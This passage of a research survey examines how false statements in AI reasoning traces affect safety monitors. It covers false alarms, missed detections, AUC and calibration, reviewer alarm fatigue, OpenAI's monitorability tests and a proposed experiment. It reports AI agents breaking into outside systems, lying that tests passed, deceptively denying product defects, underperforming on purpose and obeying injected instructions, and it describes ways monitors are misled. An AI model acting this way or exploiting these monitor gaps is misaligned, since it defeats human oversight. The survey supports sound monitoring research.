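The Mythos 5 transcript contains something similar. The model wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". Before its next action, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack on real software users and would not be okay. It then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. The first two remarks were good reasons to flag the transcript. But the model described the tool results as part of a simulation in its reasoning for 72% of its actions. Those descriptions could have drawn a monitor's attention away from the two remarks through volume alone, or falsely reassured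 it by contradicting them, and this case can't separate the two effects.

Another of Anthropic's incidents suggests that a monitor can find an admission in a long transcript. An internal research model broke into outside systems during an exercise, then realised that they were real and stopped. The monitor would have flagged this incident, but probably only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it. It flagged nothing when the trace was removed. The results suggest that this monitor scores actions separately, which may help it detect a single line. A monitor that gives one score to a whole session might do worse.

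Monitors can also miss an obvious warning sign when nothing is hiding it. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested nine language models on short exchanges in which an assistant gave a user some personal information. In some, the assistant had leaked another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program identified every case correctly, but the models' mean balanced accuracy was only 60.9%.

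In a separate comparison, telling the models to check whether the value suited the field raised their mean from 58.9% to 83.8%. More capable models did not clearly do better, though with only nine models the test could detect only a strong relationship. The task involved no reasoning traces, and the models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind current ones. The result still matters for any test of burying because it suggests that monitors would miss some warning signs even in traces without false statements.

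In other cases, the trace contains no warning sign to hide. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, 2026) gave models difficult medical cases to diagnose and looked at correct answers that the models could not have reached without a trace. For one small model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these answers and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%, but the traces almost never mentioned either influence.

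The tasks were harmless, nobody had asked the models to hide anything, and the largest model had 31 billion parameters. The traces were unfaithful because they omitted influences, so correcting every false statement in them would not have helped a monitor find those influences.

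## Do monitors learn to give traces less weight?

A monitor may give reasoning traces less weight because its developer told it not to trust what models write, or trained it on data in which traces are often wrong. People who review the monitor's flags can also tire of false alarms and start to discount the monitor itself, so a true warning gets less attention than it should.

No study appears to have trained a monitor on traces with varying amounts of confabulation and then tested it on truthful ones. The evidence below on whether monitors learn to discount traces is therefore indirect.

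### How much discounting is reasonable

Giving traces less weight is sometimes correct. A model might write "I've turned off the logging" whether or not it had done so. Suppose this sentence appears in 60% of harmful traces and 1% of harmless ones (all figures here and below are invented). It is then 60 times as common in harmful traces, which means its likelihood ratio is 60.

Now suppose that confabulation adds such a sentence to 5% of all traces, regardless of whether they are harmful or already contain one. A trace lacks the sentence only if neither source produces it, so the new shares are:

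- harmful traces: 1 − (0.40 × 0.95) = 62%
- harmless traces: 1 − (0.99 × 0.95) = 5.95%

The ratio falls to 62 ÷ 5.95, or about 10, almost entirely because more of the harmless traces contain the sentence. Even if every harmful trace contained it, the ratio would be only about 17.

A monitor that can recognise confabulations doesn't need to discount the sentence this much. If it checks the logging settings and sets aside four in five confabulated sentences, the rest remain in only 1% of traces, and the ratio recovers to about 30. The table shows the effect if 5% of traces are harmful.

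| | Harmful traces with the sentence | Harmless traces with the sentence | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a trace with the sentence is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confabulation | 60% | 1% | 60 | 76% |
| Confabulation, none recognised | 62% | 5.95% | 10 | 35% |
| Confabulation, four in five recognised | 60.4% | 1.99% | 30 | 62% |

The monitor can also mistake genuine sentences for confabulations. If it dismisses one in ten genuine sentences, the ratio barely changes, at 29, but the monitor becomes less sensitive because it now counts the sentence in only 54% of harmful traces.

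Confabulation doesn't change how informative the sentence's absence is. Harmful traces still lack the sentence 0.40 times as often as harmless ones, because the factor of 0.95 cancels out. Admissions such as "I'll skip the check and hide it" may also keep their full weight, since confabulation seems much less likely to produce them than a false report about logging.

The calculation assumes that confabulations are spread evenly, but Lu and colleagues found that false claims cluster in some traces. A monitor could therefore discount a report more heavily when other claims in the same trace are false.

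### Telling a monitor to distrust traces

The easiest way to make a monitor give less weight to traces is to tell it to. *Gaming the Judge* found that warnings partly worked on model judges, but this doesn't show whether a monitor told to distrust reassurances would also take admissions less seriously.

The most extreme way to give a trace less weight is to remove it. In Anthropic's tests on its own incidents, removing the trace helped the monitor with Mythos 5 but made it miss the attack by the internal research model.

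Without an instruction to give traces less weight, some monitors trust them too much, as the small monitor in Howe and Carroll's experiment did when it accepted the models' justifications. An instruction might work better if it distinguished between kinds of statement. For example, it could tell the monitor not to take an agent's word that an action was authorised, but to believe any stated plan to hide something.

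### What trained monitors pick up

A monitor can learn from training to give traces less weight, even if no one instructs it to. Suppose a developer uses logistic regression to train a simple classifier whose only input is whether the logging sentence is present. With the invented figures above, the classifier would give the sentence a weight of about 5 if the training data had no confabulations and about 3.25 if it did. The lower weight would suit the model that produced the data, but on a model that rarely confabulates, the classifier would give too little weight to a true warning.

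A large language model used as a monitor may not behave like this classifier. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), one of the closer experiments, trained the monitored model and left the monitor unchanged. In its customer-support task, the model might deceptively deny that a product had a defect. In scenarios that produced deception both before and after training, the share of deceptive cases that the monitor caught rose from 38.6% to 92.6%. Since detection can change this much when only the traces change, a test of whether monitors learn to give traces less weight would have to show every monitor the same traces.

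Other tests from 2026 suggest what a trained monitor might learn to look for. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks that involve inferring something about a model from its reasoning, such as whether it is about to stop thinking or whether it agreed with a user only because the user had stated a view. They established the right answers mostly by running the model many times on the same input.

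They then compared GPT-5.2, prompted to read the text, with two kinds of trained classifier: activation probes and TF-IDF, which counts the words in the trace and gives more weight to words that are rare in other traces. TF-IDF ignores word order, so it can't follow an argument. On six of the nine tasks, the best of these classifiers beat the best GPT-5.2 monitor.

The gap was especially large for predicting whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. All the probes had an AUC above 0.90, even those trained on a different kind of problem. When asked for a yes-or-no answer, GPT-5.2 predicted a stop in at least 97% of cases, but Qwen3-32B stopped in only half of them.

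On other tasks, performance depended heavily on whether the test resembled the training data. The researchers scored these tasks by multiplying sensitivity by specificity, so guessing scores 0.25. In one task, the prompt mentioned that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, and the monitor had to judge whether the model had deferred to the professor or reached it independently.

| Method | Familiar kind of question | New kind of question |
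|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Word counts | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

At detecting agreement with a user's stated view, GPT-5.2 and the probes did well on moral dilemmas but fell to about chance on questions about sarcasm. The word-count classifier's performance dropped the least. A simple measure of how undecided the model was during its reasoning did well on the sarcasm questions, with an AUC of 0.83. A classifier that seems to detect deference may therefore be detecting uncertainty instead.

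The comparison gave the trained classifiers an advantage. For the task about when a model stops thinking, they learned from 46,160 examples, while GPT-5.2 saw a handful at most. The test set for that task had only 58 cases. GPT-5.2 did better at judging whether a trace was unusually long for its question. Ivanova and colleagues don't conclude that probes or word counts are better for monitoring in general. A five-task version of the work, *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, reports that methods trained for a specific task can do well, while off-the-shelf methods and ordinary language-model monitors generalise poorly.

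These results suggest that word choice and activations contain information that a monitor can miss when it reads a trace for its argument. They provide little direct evidence about confabulation, since none of the tasks involved labelling false statements or intent to deceive. A word-count classifier can't determine whether a statement is true, so it could respond to confabulations only through the words that tend to accompany them, such as "but wait". If it learned to ignore those words in one model's traces, this might not work for another model, given the poor results on new subjects.

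### Is stated confidence a better guide than the argument?

A monitor that gives some parts of a trace less weight needs a way to identify the parts it should still rely on. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) recommends that monitors use a model's expressions of confidence and not its argument.

The study gave eight models 200 factual questions, each with a document that contradicted the right answer. Half the questions were about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. In one version, a user said they had found a source with a different answer. In another, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The models reasoned step by step, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then answered.

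In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's claim in one version and rejected it in the other. The reasoning in the two versions was still very similar, scoring 0.784 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.817 when the model gave the same answer both times. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both times that Tsutomu Seki was a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. In one version it then partly accepted a false claim that he was a politician, and in the other it rejected the claim.

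This is weak evidence that the argument is uninformative. The score mainly reflects shared subject matter, and opposite arguments about the same astronomer will mention the same facts. Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which are often where the arguments differ. A reader could easily tell the two passages about Seki apart, because in one the model suggests that there may be another person with the same name, and in the other it points out that the claim doesn't fit what it knows.

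The evidence that confidence is informative is mixed. On obscure questions, models gave slightly higher confidence ratings when they had known the answer beforehand, but the correlation was only 0.134, so knowledge explained about 2% of the variation in confidence. Confidence better predicted whether a model would follow the document. For GPT-4o, the correlation was about −0.73 on obscure questions in the two versions described above, so it usually followed the document when its confidence was low. But GPT-4o was also the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer, so its argument was informative too.

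Claude's ratings would have misled a monitor that applied one rule to every prompt. When the user had supplied the source, Claude tended to report low confidence if it followed the document. But when the prompt told Claude to use its own knowledge, it often followed the document and reported high confidence. Across all versions, the correlation between confidence and following the document was close to zero. Gemini's ratings varied little, and 91% of them were 5.

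Using the recommendation for monitoring also faces larger obstacles. The models gave confidence ratings because the prompt asked for them, and most reasoning traces contain none. The study didn't test whether a monitor judges better from the argument alone or from the rating alone, and it involved no misbehaviour.

A model's confidence may be especially unhelpful for recognising confabulations, because the model presents them as true. In the same study, Llama 4 Maverick backed up a false document by writing that it had found a village called The Hague in Nebraska, though no such village exists. A monitor would need to check a map to catch this error. An automated search found similar claims of independent knowledge in 15.2% of the responses in which Llama followed the document, or about 9% after correcting for the search's errors.

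### When reviewers hear too many false alarms

Much more evidence exists on how people respond to unreliable alarms. Researchers call the tendency to ignore such alarms the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had 138 students do a demanding task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true.

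*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. The alarm system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones in every condition. The researchers changed only how common faults were, so that the system's precision, the percentage of alarms that were true, ranged from 10% to 90%.

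When participants could not check alarms and at least half were false, 16 of the 35 participants ignored at least 90% of the alarms. This was sensible under the rules, because wrongly ignoring an alarm carried the same penalty as wrongly acting on one, and ignoring alarms left more time for another task.

The effect almost disappeared when participants could check whether an alarm was true, which took about eight seconds. Even when 90% of alarms were false, they checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. Checking left them less time for their other task. When Manzey and colleagues lengthened each check to about 14 seconds, the overall pattern stayed much the same. Adding a third task had more effect, with 3 of the 12 participants ignoring nearly all alarms when 90% were false.

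Studies of people at work are less consistent. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 alerts at five air traffic control facilities and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, which suggests they had other information about the danger.

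In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 clinicians who received more than a million reminders about patient care. For each additional reminder per appointment, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, so the number and repetition of reminders seemed to matter more than gradual loss of interest. The study was observational, and the researchers didn't check which reminders were useful.

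### What carries over to flagged traces

People who supervise AI agents can also become less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a company study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests.

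*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar trend in reviews of code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least 5 percentage points, 65% became more likely to approve, and the paper's analysis of their comments suggests this was due more to declining scrutiny than to justified trust. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each unnecessary request uses up attention that a reviewer may need for a dangerous one.

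None of these studies involved flags on reasoning traces, and neither the permission study nor the code-review study isolated the effect of false alarms. Fatigue or hurry could have made testers miss more dangerous commands late in a session even if more of the earlier requests had been worth rejecting.

The alarm experiments suggest that confabulations could reduce trust in a monitor by lowering its precision. They also suggest that the loss of trust depends on how easily a reviewer can check a flag. A reviewer can quickly use the log to check a flagged claim that 14 tests passed, but may start to ignore flags on a model's account of its own reasoning, which are much harder to check.

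The effect is probably not the same size for reasoning traces. The simulated plant processed about six containers a minute, while a reviewer may spend much longer on one flagged trace. A monitor can also quote the suspicious passage, while a red light gives no explanation. Ignoring flags would be harder to justify than it was in the experiment, because missing a model that is deceiving its developer could do far more harm than investigating an honest mistake.

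Human fatigue is also a poor guide to how automated monitors behave. In Anthropic's study, an automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and that rate did not fall as sessions got longer. When a monitor starts afresh on each trace, earlier false alarms can change its verdicts only if a developer retrains it on past verdicts or includes those verdicts in its prompt.

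## How should monitors be scored and calibrated when traces contain false statements?

Confabulations can nearly double a monitor's false alarms with little effect on the scores that researchers usually report. The following example uses invented figures.

If a monitor with 80% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate checks a million traces, of which 100 are harmful, it flags 80 harmful traces and about 1,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 80 ÷ 1,080, or about 7.4%.

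Now suppose that a fifth of the harmless traces contain a confabulation, and the monitor flags 0.5% of those. The traces with confabulations produce about 1,000 false alarms, and the other harmless traces produce about 800. Precision falls to 80 ÷ 1,880, or about 4.3%.

If staff can review only 1,080 flags, the developer has to raise the threshold, and the monitor then misses more harmful traces. The number of additional misses depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, sensitivity drops to 74.5%, so the monitor misses about 25 harmful traces instead of 20. Confabulations in harmless traces can therefore cause misses even if no harmful trace contains one.

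| | No confabulations | Confabulations, same threshold | Confabulations, same number of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,005 |
| False positive rate | 0.10% | 0.18% | 0.10% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 74.5% |
| Precision | 7.4% | 4.3% | 6.9% |
| Sensitivity × specificity | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.744 |
| AUC | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

### What the usual scores hide

The full formula for AUC counts ties as half:

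AUC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ P(S₊ = S₋)

Here S₊ is the score of a randomly chosen harmful trace and S₋ is the score of a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC weights every such pair equally. The 800 extra false alarms in the example come from fewer than one in a thousand harmless traces, so AUC hardly changes.

A monitor can have a high AUC and still catch nothing at a false positive rate a developer can tolerate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested activation probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text returned by a tool contains instructions meant to hijack an agent. One probe had an AUC of 0.922. With its threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed the injected instruction at least once in ten attempts. The result is provisional because Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases before the test. On another benchmark,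 a monitor with an AUC of 0.957 caught 64% of cases with the same 5% target. These monitors read activations, not traces, and the study didn't involve confabulation, but AUC has the same limitation for any monitor.

The detection rate at a fixed false positive rate is closer to what a developer needs, but it depends on the harmless traces used to set the threshold. If those traces contain few confabulations, a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless traces could flag 0.18% in use, as in the example. Gao found a larger discrepancy on AgentDojo, where thresholds meant to give a 10% false positive rate gave 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases.

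Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of data. Gao calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that a threshold's false positive rate is no higher than 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance that none of the 59 would exceed the threshold would be 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%. By the same formula, a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 harmless cases. A developer who wanted the same assurance for traces with confabulations would need another 3,000 harmless cases that contain them.

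OpenAI uses a score called g-mean squared, which is sensitivity multiplied by specificity, so a monitor that flags everything scores 0. *Monitoring Monitorability* explains that the researchers preferred it to F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, because models misbehave at different rates and F1 changes with that rate, even if the monitor is equally good at recognising each kind of trace. A monitor with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a g-mean squared of 0.98 whether half the traces are harmful or one in a thousand.

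This makes g-mean squared useful for comparing models but poor at revealing extra false alarms when harmful traces are rare. In the example, specificity falls only from 99.90% to 99.82%, so g-mean squared stays at 0.799. A developer would also need to report precision at a realistic rate of harmful traces.

### How OpenAI builds its test cases

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The evaluations use three methods to establish the right answer for the monitor.

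Outcome-property evaluations label the model's behaviour from its actions or output. For example, researchers give a model a coding task with requirements meant to be impossible. If the tests pass, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find evidence of this.

Process evaluations use mathematics and physics problems that have only a few known solutions. If a model answers correctly, it has almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find it in the trace. A model that answers incorrectly may still have used one of them and made an arithmetic error. These evaluations therefore have no clear negative cases, so the researchers set specificity to 1. They used a few handmade cases to check that monitors don't report a valid solution every time, but false alarms can't lower the score.

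Intervention evaluations run a model many times with and without a change to the prompt, such as a hint that the answer is D. The monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer. These evaluations mainly test monitors on unfaithful reasoning, not confabulation.

Sensitivity is hard to define in these evaluations, because a model that answers D might have chosen it without the hint. Suppose it picks D in 85% of runs with the hint and 25% of runs without it. At least (85 − 25) ÷ 85, or 71%, of the D answers in the hinted runs must be due to the hint, but nobody can tell which ones. OpenAI therefore gives the monitor full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least 71% of those answers, and proportionally less if it flags fewer.

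A monitor can get full marks on this measure and still miss some of the answers that the hint caused. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the measure is only an upper bound on the share of those answers that the monitor catches, and derives a lower bound. In the example, a monitor that flags exactly 71% of the D answers might have caught anywhere from 58% to 100% of those that the hint caused. The bounds can also move in opposite directions. When Fu and colleagues trained a small model to write more informative traces, its score on one task rose by 12.45 points using the upper bound and fell by 6.22 using the lower.

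### Excluded cases, noise and disputed labels

OpenAI leaves out many cases it can't score. If a hint doesn't make the hinted answer more common, OpenAI drops the problem from the calculation, along with any false alarms the monitor raised on it. It doesn't report an intervention result if fewer than 10% of the problems show an effect, or an outcome-property result if there are fewer than three positive cases. Because different models respond to different hints, two models that take the same test may be scored on different problems.

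*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that random variation will make a hint with no effect look effective on about half the problems. The original method kept those problems and penalised the monitor for failing to find an influence that didn't exist. In one evaluation that gave models a reason to underperform on purpose, g-mean squared appeared to drop late in training, although the model had mostly stopped underperforming.

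Guan and colleagues now split the 30 runs in each condition into 18 that decide whether the effect is large enough and 12 that produce the score, so a lucky result in the first group can't inflate the score. With this change, the late part of training has too few valid problems to report, and the apparent drop disappears.

Outcome-property evaluations avoid the problem of invisible influence but depend on accurate labels. In two of OpenAI's sabotage environments, monitors often flagged models that had tried to carry out the sabotage and failed. These flags were false alarms under the original labels, so the researchers filtered out some of the cases. In another environment, Flaky-tools, the model's tools or necessary information are missing, and a model judge decides whether the agent lied about finishing or failed to admit that it couldn't. An agent that wrongly believed it had finished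 might also be labelled "misbehaved". Its trace would show no intent to deceive, so a monitor that correctly classified the case as an honest mistake would be scored as having missed misbehaviour.

OpenAI still uses the suite, and its latest results show how harmless traces can affect the score. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scores lower overall than GPT-5.6 Sol when the monitor sees only the trace, mostly because Astra writes shorter traces that often omit or weaken the evidence. On impossible coding tasks, however, Astra scores slightly higher once its traces are long. OpenAI found that this was not a real improvement, because the monitor had flagged some of Sol's harmless traces, which contained temporary hacks that Sol later reverted or other work that looked like cheating.

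Confabulations could affect the score in the same way, although these were not confabulations. If a model stopped making false claims about its tests, its harmless traces might look less suspicious, and its g-mean squared would rise even if its harmful traces revealed no more than before. The suite doesn't report results separately for traces with and without false statements, so readers couldn't tell from the score alone why it rose.

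There is still no settled way to evaluate monitorability. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests may be unrealistic, that models may recognise them as tests, and that there will be less misbehaviour to detect as models become better aligned. It can still test monitors on ordinary reasoning, but says it is unclear how well those results predict real failures. *Monitoring Monitorability* also didn't set its monitors' thresholds to a fixed false positive rate on ordinary traffic. OpenAI suspects that the rate there is lower than in the tests, and says, from experience rather than measurement, that false alarms have not been a major limitation for deception monitors on its internal coding traffic.

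### When a score stops matching the risk

Calibration is about whether a monitor's scores can be read as probabilities. A monitor is calibrated if, for every score p, the share of traces with that score that are harmful is also p:

P(harmful | score = p) = p

Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the traces into groups by score, find the gap between each group's average score and the share of its traces that are harmful, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

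For example, a monitor gives 100 traces a score of 0.2, and 20 of them are harmful. It gives another 100 a score of 0.8, but only 60 of those are harmful. The gaps between the score and the harmful fraction are 0 and 0.2, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is their average, 0.1.

An ECE of zero doesn't mean that a monitor is useful. In this example, 80 of the 200 traces are harmful, so a monitor that gave every trace a score of 0.4 would have an ECE of zero but couldn't distinguish harmful traces from harmless ones. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of models that grade reasoning steps, warns about this weakness. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), doesn't have this weakness. Lower Brier scores are better, and the original monitor's is 0.22, compared with 0.24 for the monitor that always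 returns 0.4.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes how to split the Brier score into three parts: miscalibration, how well the scores separate traces with different risks, and a term that depends only on how common harm is. For the original monitor, the Brier score is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. Researchers could use the split to test whether confabulations worsen the monitor's calibration, its ability to separate traces by risk, or both.

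In the example of a million traces, confabulations mainly make the monitor's probabilities less accurate, while its AUC falls by only 0.001. Suppose the monitor was calibrated before confabulations appeared, so the traces it flagged had an average score of 7.4%. If flagged traces still average 7.4% afterwards, the monitor overstates the risk by about 70%, because only 4.3% of them are harmful.

The developer could lower all the scores so that they average 4.3% across flagged traces, but they would still be wrong for traces with confabulations and for traces without them. Suppose that a fifth of the harmful traces contain a confabulation, and that the monitor catches 80% of harmful traces whether or not they contain one. Among flagged traces with a confabulation, 16 of about 1,016 are harmful, or 1.6%. Among flagged traces without one, 64 of about 864 are harmful, or 7.4%. The adjusted scores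 would overstate the risk for the first group and understate it for the second. Researchers should therefore test calibration separately for each group.

### What published tests of calibration found

Good overall calibration can hide errors of this kind. The clearest evidence comes from Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) used it to detect ten kinds of failure, including deception and hallucination, across 44 benchmarks. Jev saw the inputs and outputs of five small models, but not their reasoning traces. When the researchers pooled results from the benchmarks that allowed a standard yes-or-no question and had enough cases to score, Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.047. The median ECE for individual benchmarks was 0.168, compared with 0.074 for a perfectly calibrated detector on samples of the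 same size.

Jev ranked cases well, with a median AUC of 0.905 in the calibration analysis, but its average probability typically differed from the true failure rate by 12.5 percentage points. Guo and colleagues attribute this error to Jev having no information about how common each failure was. A standard correction that estimates those rates without labels made Jev's decisions worse.

Fitting a new threshold on ten labelled cases helped more, raising the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793. But the gain came from benchmarks whose labels nobody had validated. On those with validated labels, the new threshold did slightly worse than the default of 0.5. Ten labelled cases would also be far too few for a developer whose traffic contains one harmful trace in 10,000, since all ten would probably be harmless.

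Some detectors are well calibrated but poor at telling hallucinations from accurate output. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, the best-calibrated method had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.083 after a correction to its scores, but an AUC of only 0.527, barely better than guessing. Another method ranked cases better but had an ECE of 0.368, because it put 74% of its scores between 0.9 and 1.0 whether or not there was a hallucination.

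*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a monitor that failed when its baseline for normal traces was set too low. The monitor tracks a signal as a model writes and raises an alarm if the signal stays above the baseline for long enough. The researchers first set the baseline at 0.15, but healthy traces averaged 0.23, so the monitor fired on 93–95% of all outputs. Its alarms were no more accurate than picking traces at random.

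Raising the baseline to 0.41 made the monitor much more selective. On the uncompressed model, where 38% of traces were bad, 57% of its alarms were correct and it caught 56% of the bad traces. Its false alarm rate was still about 20%, four times the intended 5%. This monitor flags faulty reasoning, not misconduct, but a misconduct monitor could go wrong in much the same way if its developer calibrated it on traces with few confabulations and then used it on a model that confabulates often.

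Prompts can also shift the balance between false alarms and misses. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested language models as monitors for several kinds of misbehaviour. When the prompt asked for evidence, monitors missed fewer safety and permission violations but raised many more false alarms. The paper suggests that the monitors read too much into text that is easy to quote. A false claim to have run the tests is easy to quote, so such prompts might make confabulations more damaging, but the benchmark's results don't isolate that effect.

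No study appears to have measured how the calibration of a trace monitor changes with the rate of confabulation.

### An experiment that could answer the question

To test whether confabulations make monitors less accurate, researchers would need pairs of harmful traces and pairs of harmless ones. The actions in each pair should match, but only one trace should contain a naturally occurring confabulation. Researchers could run the same agent on the same task many times and pair up runs with equivalent tool calls. In a harmless pair, for example, the agent might fix a bug with the same edit and run no tests in both runs, but write in only one that all 14 tests passed. In a harmful pair, it might delete a customer database without permission in both runs, but make a false statement beforehand in only one.

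The comparisons would then be fairly simple:

| Comparison | What to measure | Possible effect of confabulation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless traces with and without a confabulation | Difference in false positive rate | More false alarms |
| Harmful traces with and without a confabulation | Difference in miss rate | More misses |
| Harmful against harmless traces, within each condition | AUC | Worse ranking |
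| Scores against outcomes, within each condition | ECE and Brier score | Misleading probabilities |

Researchers should record what each false statement is about, whether the agent later retracts it, and whether it makes the agent's conduct look better or worse. If false reassurances cause misses and false claims about tests cause false alarms, an average over all confabulations could hide both effects.

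Evaluators should run each monitor three ways, giving it only the trace, only the actions, or both. When given only the actions, the monitor should score matched traces about the same. If it doesn't, the matching has failed, and the difference in scores can't be due to the false statement alone.

Intent is the hardest thing to label, because a lie may leave no sign in the trace. Researchers should rely as much as possible on evidence from outside the disputed sentence, such as what information was in the agent's context and whether false statements become more common when the agent has a reason to deceive. At least two reviewers should label each case without seeing the monitor's score. They need an "unclear" option, and researchers should report the results with unclear cases counted as lies, counted as mistakes, and left out. Harm is easier to label, because researchers can define it by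 actions that break an explicit rule.

Using the same task in each pair controls for much of the problem's difficulty. But traces with natural confabulations tend to be longer and more hesitant, so researchers would still need to match or adjust for length and expressions of doubt. Length matters especially for a monitor that scores each step separately, because a longer trace gives it more chances to raise a false alarm even if every statement is true.

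As a second test, researchers could edit the false sentence in some traces to make it true, and make an equally small but harmless edit in others. This would isolate the effect of the falsehood better than matching. But an edited sentence may fit poorly with the text around it, so this test should supplement the comparison of unedited traces.

The experiment would also need to be large. With independent samples, researchers would need about 3,000 harmless traces of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. To have the same chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 75%, they would need about 1,100 harmful traces of each kind. Matching the traces well might reduce these numbers.

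A test set with that many harmful traces would exaggerate precision. If half the traces were harmful, a monitor with 80% sensitivity and a 0.5% false positive rate would have a precision of 99.4%. If one in 10,000 were harmful, its precision would be 1.6%. Researchers would have to reweight both precision and calibration to the rate of harmful traces expected in use.

Finding over a thousand natural harmful traces of each kind may not be possible outside a large AI company. Other researchers would probably have to instruct or train models to misbehave, and those models might confabulate differently from a model that misbehaves on its own. Results for harmless traces would be easier to obtain and trust, so researchers could measure the effect on false alarms first.

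## Does checking claims before judging intent help?

When a monitor reads that an agent "ran the tests and all 14 passed", it has to determine whether the statement is true and, if not, whether the agent meant to deceive. Monitors usually combine both judgments into one score. In one prompt from *Telling FIBS*, for example, the monitor gives a suspicion score from 0 to 100 for whether the agent has done anything the user didn't ask for. A developer could instead have one component check the agent's claims and pass the results to another that judges intent.

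No study appears to have compared intent judgements on the same traces with and without checking claims first. Researchers have tested parts of this approach, and their results suggest that checks can make a monitor much better at catching false reports, but that they often don't show why the agent made them.

### From trace to verdict

The first step is to extract the claims. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), a study of hallucination in research agents, has useful rules for this. Each claim must be indivisible, keep any conditions that affect its meaning, and be objectively verifiable, which excludes speculation and opinion. The rules also put the agent's plans in a separate list. A monitor that judges intent needs that list, because a plan such as "no time for the tests, I'll say they passed" may be the best evidence of a lie.

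The second step is to sort the claims by what could settle them.

| Subject of the claim | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions | "I ran the tests" | The command log |
| Files | "The test file has 14 tests" | The files themselves |
| Mathematics | "The total is 102" | A calculation |
| The outside world | "This standard dates from 1998" | A search or reference work |
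| The agent's situation | "This is the staging copy" | Settings or the user's messages, if they cover it |
| The agent's own reasoning | "I chose this because it is faster" | No ordinary record |

Next, the checker tests each claim and labels the result. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes an audit with four labels: the evidence supports the claim, the evidence contradicts it, the claim isn't in the context, or nobody can verify it. Separate labels keep a monitor from treating an unconfirmed claim as a false one. The audit then works out an answer using only the verified steps, but a monitor should also keep the false ones, since a false statement may be part of a deception.

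Finally, a separate model judges intent. It should receive the original trace, the agent's plans, and each check's result with the evidence behind it, and it should be able to answer "unclear".

### What the log settles about the 14 tests

The agent's sentence contains three claims: that there are 14 tests, that the agent ran them, and that they all passed. The checker can count the tests in the file, search the log for a test run, and run the tests itself on the agent's final code.

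Suppose the file has 14 tests, the log has no record of a test run, and all 14 pass when the checker runs them. The code is sound, so the developer can merge it. But if the log is complete, including commands from any second agent, the report is still false because the agent never saw the tests pass.

The log may also support one explanation over another. A syntax check would make a careless summary more likely, and a test run that crashed halfway would show that the agent at least tried to run the tests. If the agent only read the test file, it could have either made an honest error or lied.

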